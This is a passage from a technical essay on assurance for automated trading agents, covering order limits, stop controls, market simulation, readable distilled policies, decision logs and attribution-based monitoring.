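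A simple control for the order-buying agent would send

order = min(agent's order, 2,000 shares, shares left to buy)

No order can exceed 2,000 shares or the quantity the client still wants, whatever the network outputs. This limit holds even in untested market conditions, whereas no attribution could guarantee that. But it depends on a correct count of the shares left, which Knight Capital's router lacked. The limit also does not establish that an order for 1,900 shares is sensible.

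A stop control halts the agent altogether. Bloomfield and Wetherilt's comparison suggests stating both how often it may fail when needed and how often it may act without cause. If a tester injects 300 varied faults and the control stops the agent every time, the broker can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1% of faults of that kind. A control that wrongly stops one order in 1,000 could leave 0.1% of orders unfinished, more than twice the rate for the agent alone.

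Live experience accumulates too slowly to replace these tests. Bloomfield and Wetherilt estimated that France's computerised reactor protection systems had responded to only about 500 shutdowns after many years of use.

Imrie and colleagues also mention shielding, in which a control replaces a dangerous action with a predefined safe one. In trading, a safe action is hard to define. Buying nothing avoids a bad price but may miss the deadline, and a market maker that stops quoting still holds its inventory.

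### Effects on the market

Replaying historical data cannot test whether the agent disrupts the market, because the recorded traders do not react to its orders. The broker needs a simulator in which other traders respond and the tester can run several agents together. The results show how the agent behaves in the conditions the tester chose, including some that have never occurred. They apply to the live market only to the extent that the simulated traders behave like real ones.

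Attribution can help identify agents whose trading might amplify price moves. If the gradient of the order size with respect to a recent price rise is positive, the agent buys more as the price climbs, and its purchases can then push the price higher. Suppose that buying 1,000 shares raises the price by one step, and that each step makes agents of this type buy another 500 shares in total. An initial purchase of 1,000 shares leads to purchases of 500, then 250, and so on, for a total approaching 2,000. If each step triggered purchases of 1,200 shares instead, every round would be larger than the last until a limit or a shortage of sellers stopped the buying.

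Besides the gradient, this calculation requires the broker to estimate how far purchases move the price and how many similar agents are trading, though it may have no way of knowing how many there are. Bloomfield and Wetherilt say that problems caused by interactions between algorithms are the hardest to understand. They imagine a market that can tolerate a single rogue algorithm and has separate protection against harmful collective behaviour.

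The broker should therefore make claims about what it can control. It might promise that the agent never buys more than 10% of the volume traded in any five-minute period, and that the agent moves the price by less than 0.2% in a stated set of simulations.

Retraining the agent affects the four claims differently. The order-size limit still holds, because it doesn't depend on the network, and the forbidden field is still absent. The completion rates and market simulations describe the old network, so the broker must produce them again. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), which concerns a different type of agent, similarly does not let evidence from one deployment count towards another. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (2025) proposes a way to keep a case current, in which people from several disciplines first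 agree on the claims and software then gathers evidence continuously from sources such as automated tests.

### Policies that people can read

Much of this work becomes easier if the firm deploys a policy that people can read. With a rule such as "buy half the volume on offer when behind schedule, otherwise nothing", a reviewer can see every input and work out the order in any state by hand. The firm may have to give up some performance in return.

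*So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, published in July 2025, describes a way to distil a complex policy into a linear one, which means training the linear policy to copy it from stored decisions. Plain copying treats all decisions as equally important. This method also uses the advantage of each action, which is its Q-value minus the expected reward from following the original policy in that state. Training tries to increase

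expected advantage − *η* × squared difference between the two policies' action probabilities

where *η* sets how much close imitation counts.

A small example shows why the advantage helps. Suppose a linear policy can match the original policy either in 95 quiet states, where each wrong choice loses 0.001, or in five volatile states, where each loses 1. Plain copying matches the quiet states and loses 5 in total, while taking the advantage into account matches the volatile states and loses only 0.095.

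The original agent in the trading test used boosted decision trees, not a neural network. It received times, prices and volumes from an order book and chose whether to hold one unit of an asset, owe one unit or hold nothing. The researchers read a single rule from the linear policy's weights: buy if the volume at the best bid exceeds the volume at the best offer, and sell short if it is smaller.

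The study plots both policies' profits over six random seeds and describes the linear policy's performance as satisfactory, but does not quantify how much performance is lost by using it. The test also had no trading costs, although a rule that reverses its position whenever the larger volume changes sides would trade very often, and costs could easily turn its profit into a loss. Without costs, the researchers used only one round of the training algorithm, so the original agent in effect predicted the next price change and did not plan ahead. An execution agent with a deadline would be a harder test of the method.

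Most inputs had substantial importance scores in the original agent's trees, while the linear policy relies mainly on two. The other inputs may have been redundant, or the original agent may need them in rare but important states. If the firm deploys the linear policy, this uncertainty doesn't matter, because the weights people read are the ones that determine the orders. If it keeps the original agent, the linear policy is only a surrogate, and a reader can't tell from it what the agent will do when the two disagree.

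A readable policy can still be bad. Anyone who guessed this rule could post a large bid, wait for the agent to buy, and then cancel the bid. But a reviewer can spot that weakness by reading the rule before the agent trades.

The firm can also measure how much performance it would lose by using a readable policy. On Espana and colleagues' test, a readable policy that averaged −0.28, against the network's −0.259, would keep about four fifths of the network's lead over the even schedule. Many firms might accept that loss for a much simpler assurance case.

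### What logs and live monitoring can prove

A firm that keeps the network will rely heavily on its decision log. For every decision, the log should store the inputs, any memory the agent carried over, the network's version and output, any change a limit made to that output, and the order sent.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) tested what records of this kind establish. Liu trained eight agents on each of two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging a jointed arm, and extracted simple rules from their logs. The study separates six properties that people might call auditability.

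| Property | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Nobody has altered the record, and replaying it gives the same steps | Passed every check |
| Lossless coding | The compressed record restores the original exactly | Passed, but took more space than ordinary compression |
| Rule coverage | The extracted rules apply to the states that occur | The agents' pooled rules covered 98% of decisions with the pole and 96% with the arm |
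| Behavioural agreement | Two agents choose the same action in new states | 51.4% in the pole task, about what chance would give |
| Composition quality | A policy that combines the agents' rules performs well | Depended on how Liu built the rules and which agent served as the comparison |
| Value-model reliability | Estimates of future reward are good enough to choose actions | Failed in both tasks |

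The integrity checks replayed nearly 2.9 million recorded steps, and when Liu changed one reward in a copy of a log, the checker rejected the copy at the first step. Although the records were perfect, they did not show how alike the agents were. Two of the pole-balancing agents shared 58% of their combined rules and gave the same action in all 77 conditions that both sets of rules covered, but they agreed on only about half of 10,000 new states.

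One likely reason is that the rules divided each input into just four ranges, so a single rule covered many different states. The disagreement is also less surprising because one agent balanced the pole for the full 500 steps while the other averaged 131. The figure comes from only one pair of agents, but that pair is still a clear counterexample to the idea that agents with similar rules must behave similarly.

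A trading log could prove that the agent received a price of 100.01 and chose to buy half the volume on offer, and that the saved network makes the same choice given the same inputs. It could not prove why the network chose that action or, as Liu points out, that the recorder was honest. Liu could also replay each task's response to an action, whereas a trading firm can rerun its agent's decision but not the market's reaction.

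Live monitoring checks whether costs, unfinished orders, blocked orders and the agent's share of trading stay within the expected range, which the log alone does not do. It can reveal a problem soon enough for someone to act. But *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* notes that checks on a running system apply only to the runs observed. Six months of monitoring in calm markets is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would behave in a crash.

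### Attribution as an alarm

Attributions may be more useful for monitoring than for proving any of the four claims. A firm could compute them for every decision, compare each day's averages with a normal range, and investigate when an input becomes much more or less important. This might reveal, before the agent's costs rise, that it has begun to rely on something new.

False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose the agent has five inputs, each with its own alarm, and the firm sets each alarm to have a 1% chance of sounding on an ordinary day. Over 250 trading days, that produces about 12 false alarms. If the agent's behaviour really changes twice in the year and the system catches both changes, about six alarms in seven are false. A firm with 20 such agents would get roughly one false alarm every trading day, and its staff would probably start to ignore them. Waiting until an alarm sounds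 on two consecutive days would help, but unusual market conditions often last longer than a day, so this would remove fewer false alarms than it would if each day were independent.

Many of these alarms would reflect a change in the market, not in the policy. With a zero baseline and an order below its cap, the toy policy's attribution to cheapness is 0.4*g*. If rising prices reduce the average *g* from 0.5 to 0.1, the average attribution drops from 0.20 to 0.04 even though the policy is the same.

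Computing attributions on a fixed set of test states prevents them from varying with the market. An unchanged network without randomness must then give the same attributions every day if the explanation method uses the same settings and random seed. Comparing the network's file with the approved version would detect a replacement more easily, so the fixed set is mainly useful after retraining. Even then, importance can shift between two correlated prices while the orders stay the same, and the agent's orders can all halve without changing some attributions. The firm should therefore compare the old and new agents' orders on those states first, and use attributions to help explain any differences.

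An alarm on live attributions should start an investigation rather than stop the agent automatically. Limits on losses, positions and order sizes are better triggers for a stop because they measure the harm directly.

### What to report with an attribution

A firm that submits an attribution as evidence should identify the network's version, state the scale of each input, and report at least the five items below. The examples are illustrative. If an item is missing, the reader should draw a narrower conclusion. For instance, without results from several training seeds, a ranking of inputs applies only to the network for which it was computed.

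| Item | Example of an adequate entry | What the reader can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained | Number of shares ordered, after all limits | Whether the attribution concerns the trade or a forecast of reward |
| Baseline | The state an even schedule would have reached at the same moment; for Shapley values, also the rule for replacing inputs | Which comparison the numbers describe |
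| Data | 5,000 live decisions from March 2026, averaged by absolute size, with the last minute before each deadline shown separately | Whether the result covers the situations in the claim |
| Random seeds | Five agents trained from different seeds, and ten repeats of the explanation for each | Whether the ranking survives retraining and repetition |
| Tests passed and failed | Realistic changes to the top-ranked input moved the order more than changes to random or correlated inputs did; the scores changed when the tester randomised the weights | Whether there is reason to think the attribution describes the network |
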